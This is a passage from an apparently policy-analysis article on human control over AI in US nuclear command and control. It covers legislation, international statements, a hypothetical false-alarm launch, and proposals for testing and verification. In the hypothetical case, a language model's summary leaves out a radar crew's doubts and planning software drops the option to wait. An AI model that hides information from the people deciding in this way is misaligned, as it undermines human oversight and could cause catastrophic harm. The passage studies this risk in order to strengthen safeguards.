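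No one has publicly confirmed that the review is finished. On 24 November Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley asked Hegseth for a classified briefing on it and for answers to written questions by 15 December, according to Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration’s tactical nuclear plans*. The review will inform new presidential guidance on using nuclear weapons. Liang notes that the law requires the executive branch to give Congress a summary of the changes 60 days before they take effect, so legislators could then ask whether the 2022 promise still applies.

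The review could affect AI's role even if it never mentions AI. A larger number of limited options would give planners more to compare in a crisis, and so more reason to want software that ranks and summarises them.

The administration is changing the rules for conventional weapons faster. In January Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to let the military put their models to "any lawful use". In June Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not clearly define them. If suppliers cannot set their own limits, only the law and the military's rules restrict how STRATCOM uses a commercial model, and section 1638 does not forbid any specific use.

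### What other nuclear states have promised

In a 2022 United Nations working paper, Britain, France and the United States made almost the same promise as that year's posture review, pledging "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. Shanahan points out that the paper does not mention AI. He also reports that the State Department's draft of a 2023 declaration on military AI recommended this practice to all governments, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

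China at first rejected the US position that autonomous systems should be kept away from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Tarun Chhabra, the White House National Security Council's director of technology, said Chinese officials did so at talks in Geneva in May 2024, according to The Washington Times (2024). The officials said that even discussing such systems with the United States would undermine deterrence. This account of the refusal comes only from the US side.

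Six months later, in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The public record does not show why China changed its position. China may have found this statement easier to accept because it covers only the decision, not the warning and advice that come before it. The statement is not binding, and Saalman notes that China has not made clear what it means by "human control".

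In a 2025 white paper on arms control, China returned to an older and vaguer phrase, human control of "relevant weapon systems". The phrase could cover nuclear weapons, so it does not retract the 2024 statement, but Saalman sees the change as a sign that China's position is ambiguous and could shift again.

Russia joined neither the 2022 working paper nor the 2024 statement. A narrow promise that a human controls the decision to use nuclear weapons can require little. Even Russia's Perimeter system would satisfy it if an officer makes the final decision, as in some accounts.

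### A mistaken launch that follows the rules

In this hypothetical case, a person gives every order. During a war, warning software combines satellite and radar data and reports with high confidence that two missiles are heading for a US base overseas, although the base is not under attack. Planning software drops the option to wait because it scores badly on speed. A language model then writes a one-page summary that leaves out a radar crew's doubts about the track. Officers approve each result within seconds. The president reads the page, chooses the first option and confirms his identity, and the crews launch.

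| Commitment | Status | What it covers | Would this case break it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 posture review | Executive policy, not renewed | Informing and executing the decision | Unclear, because officers approved each result |
| Section 1638 | Law, as a statement of policy | Weapons, checking orders and executing them | Probably not |
| Biden–Xi statement | Not binding | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
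| Block Nuclear Launch bill | Not enacted | Launch by an autonomous system | Probably not |
| Slotkin's bill | Proposed | Executing a launch or detonation | No |
| Senate committee's text | Proposed | The decision to launch or detonate | No, because the president decided |
| Gillibrand's bill | Proposed | Targeting and launch | Possibly, because software helped choose the strike |

The officers' approvals satisfy the 2022 promise if being "in the loop" only means pressing a button before the process continues, but not if it requires a realistic chance of noticing an error and stopping it. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that people who trust a system too much can go from making a decision to watching the software make it. Shanahan adds that leaders may have no time in a crisis to ask how AI shaped the intelligence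 they receive.

Engineers could measure human control by counting the errors that get past the software and the person together:

errors that get through = software's error rate × share of its errors that the person misses

A rule that only requires an officer to be present doesn't ensure that the officer catches the software's errors. In an invented example, the software is wrong in 1 per cent of cases and the officer misses one in ten of its errors, so mistakes get through in 0.1 per cent of cases. A new version is wrong in only 0.2 per cent of cases, but the officer comes to trust it and misses eight errors in ten. Mistakes then get through in 0.16 per cent of cases, although the software makes a fifth as many errors. Both versions would satisfy the rule equally.

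### Limits on particular tasks

A ban on AI making the launch decision would have changed nothing in the hypothetical case. A limit on earlier steps would be more useful. It could, for example, let software label a doubtful track or rank an option but not hide either. Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI targeting is the closest current bill, although it would prohibit more than such a limit.

In the United States, Congress could enforce such a limit through its control of spending, as the Block Nuclear Launch bill would have done. Auditors could then trace which contracts paid for AI and what the software was allowed to do. Inspectors could feed test tracks and options into a system and check that all of them reached the operator.

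These checks would not catch AI-generated information arriving from a conventional network or an office chatbot. Shanahan therefore wants US leaders to require staff to disclose any use of generative AI, such as a language model, in assessments that support nuclear options. Inspectors could compare the disclosures with computer records of what staff used, if those records covered each assessment as it moved between networks.

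Verification between rival countries is much harder. According to the Federation of American Scientists' memo, states may have no way to confirm that people control another country's nuclear weapons. Inspectors can count missiles, but engineers can change software after the inspectors leave. A government could show a rival the switches its launch officers use, but this would not prove that the weapons can't be launched automatically. It would also be reluctant to open its command system to inspection, since an opponent could learn how to disable it.

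The main objection to limits is that they would rule out useful tools. Section 1638 itself lists possible benefits, including better-protected early warning networks and planning that reduces the risk of collateral damage. A ban on all AI in nuclear targeting might forbid software that warned a planner about a hospital near a target. Saalman cites a 2018 report from Tsinghua University in China, which argues that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when rivals do not trust each other.

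This objection is strong against a ban on every use of AI that informs a nuclear decision. It has little force against a ban on AI making the decision, because STRATCOM's commanders say they do not want AI to do that. A rule against AI hiding tracks or options from operators would preserve most of the benefits, though operators would have more to read.

The bills would leave most of these uses of AI unrestricted. Responsible Statecraft quotes González as calling it misleading to suggest that the proposed legislation would "prohibit" the military's use of AI.

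### Testing and independent review

The Federation of American Scientists' memo recommends testing AI together with the people who will use it, in conditions close to real ones. Some operators should be tired, distracted or under pressure, and testers should simulate attacks on the system. The tests could measure how often neither the software nor the operator catches an error, and a certificate could set the highest acceptable rate of such errors.

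A possible standard appears in Slotkin's bill, which would let the secretary of defense waive its limits on an autonomous weapon only after certifying that the weapon errs no more often than trained people doing the same work under the same conditions. That test would be difficult to apply to nuclear warning because nobody knows how often officers would misjudge a real attack. Simulations could provide an estimate, but showing with 95 per cent confidence that mistakes get through less than once in 1,000 cases would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. Testers might have to repeat the trials after each major software update.

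The Senate committee's text would make the Pentagon's office of operational testing responsible for checking military AI under realistic conditions, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. To ensure the tests happened, Congress would also have to write them into law, because the Pentagon's new Barrier Removal Board can waive internal requirements but not legal ones. Mandatory tests would delay new tools, and crews might have to keep using an older one with known faults in the meantime.

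Tests can miss problems that testers don't think to check for, so the memo also calls for a common method of assessing AI risks across the nuclear enterprise. STRATCOM, NNSA and several Pentagon offices would write the method, and STRATCOM and the Pentagon's chief AI office would apply it. The memo also proposes that the AI office and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, join the Nuclear Weapons Council, where defence and energy officials approve military requirements for nuclear weapons. Adding them would bring in AI expertise, but the risk assessment would not be independent, because STRATCOM would be judging tools that it wants to use.

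Congress has already called for an independent study of nuclear weapons, NC3 and the warning system, partly to prevent unauthorised or accidental use, in the defence act for fiscal year 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service. Another law requires an annual assessment of how well NC3 would withstand cyberattack. Congress could add AI to either requirement and receive the results in a classified report.

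Reviewers would also need evidence of how the software performs in daily use. Both versions of the 2027 defence act would set up a system for recording AI failures, and the Senate version would also cover near misses. If the records showed that officers rarely caught the software's mistakes, reviewers would have reason to doubt that human approval gave much protection. However, few outside experts have the clearances for this work, and the public would have to trust the findings without being able to read them.

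### Crisis calls and longer decision time

Some safeguards, such as a crisis line between leaders, do not require access to software. In the hypothetical case, the president could have called the other country's leader before responding. Two governments can check that a crisis line works by making regular test calls and recording how long it takes to reach someone with authority. Neither has to reveal anything about its command system, so China might find this easier to accept than talks about AI in nuclear forces.

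A call would not restrict any useful tool, but it would take time, and a government that had launched an attack could lie about it. The president would still need other evidence, such as a direct report from the radar crew, and time to obtain it.

More time to decide would make most of the other safeguards more effective. With an hour instead of a few minutes, an officer could notice that the radar crew disagreed and tell the president. Waiting would not have put the land-based missiles at risk in this case, although it would in a large attack on the United States.

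A rival can see some of the preparations that allow a president to wait before retaliating, even though it cannot inspect the president's plans. These preparations include more mobile command posts and exercises in which forces retaliate after an attack has landed.

US strategy also affects how long other leaders feel able to wait before launching. According to Liang, NBC News reported that the nuclear strategy review would put less emphasis on damage limitation. The Arms Control Association argues that this requirement encourages Russia and China to launch early in a crisis, before US weapons can destroy theirs. Dropping it could give their leaders more time to check a warning. But they would have to believe the change was real, and the United States would still have accurate missiles and tools for tracking mobile launchers.
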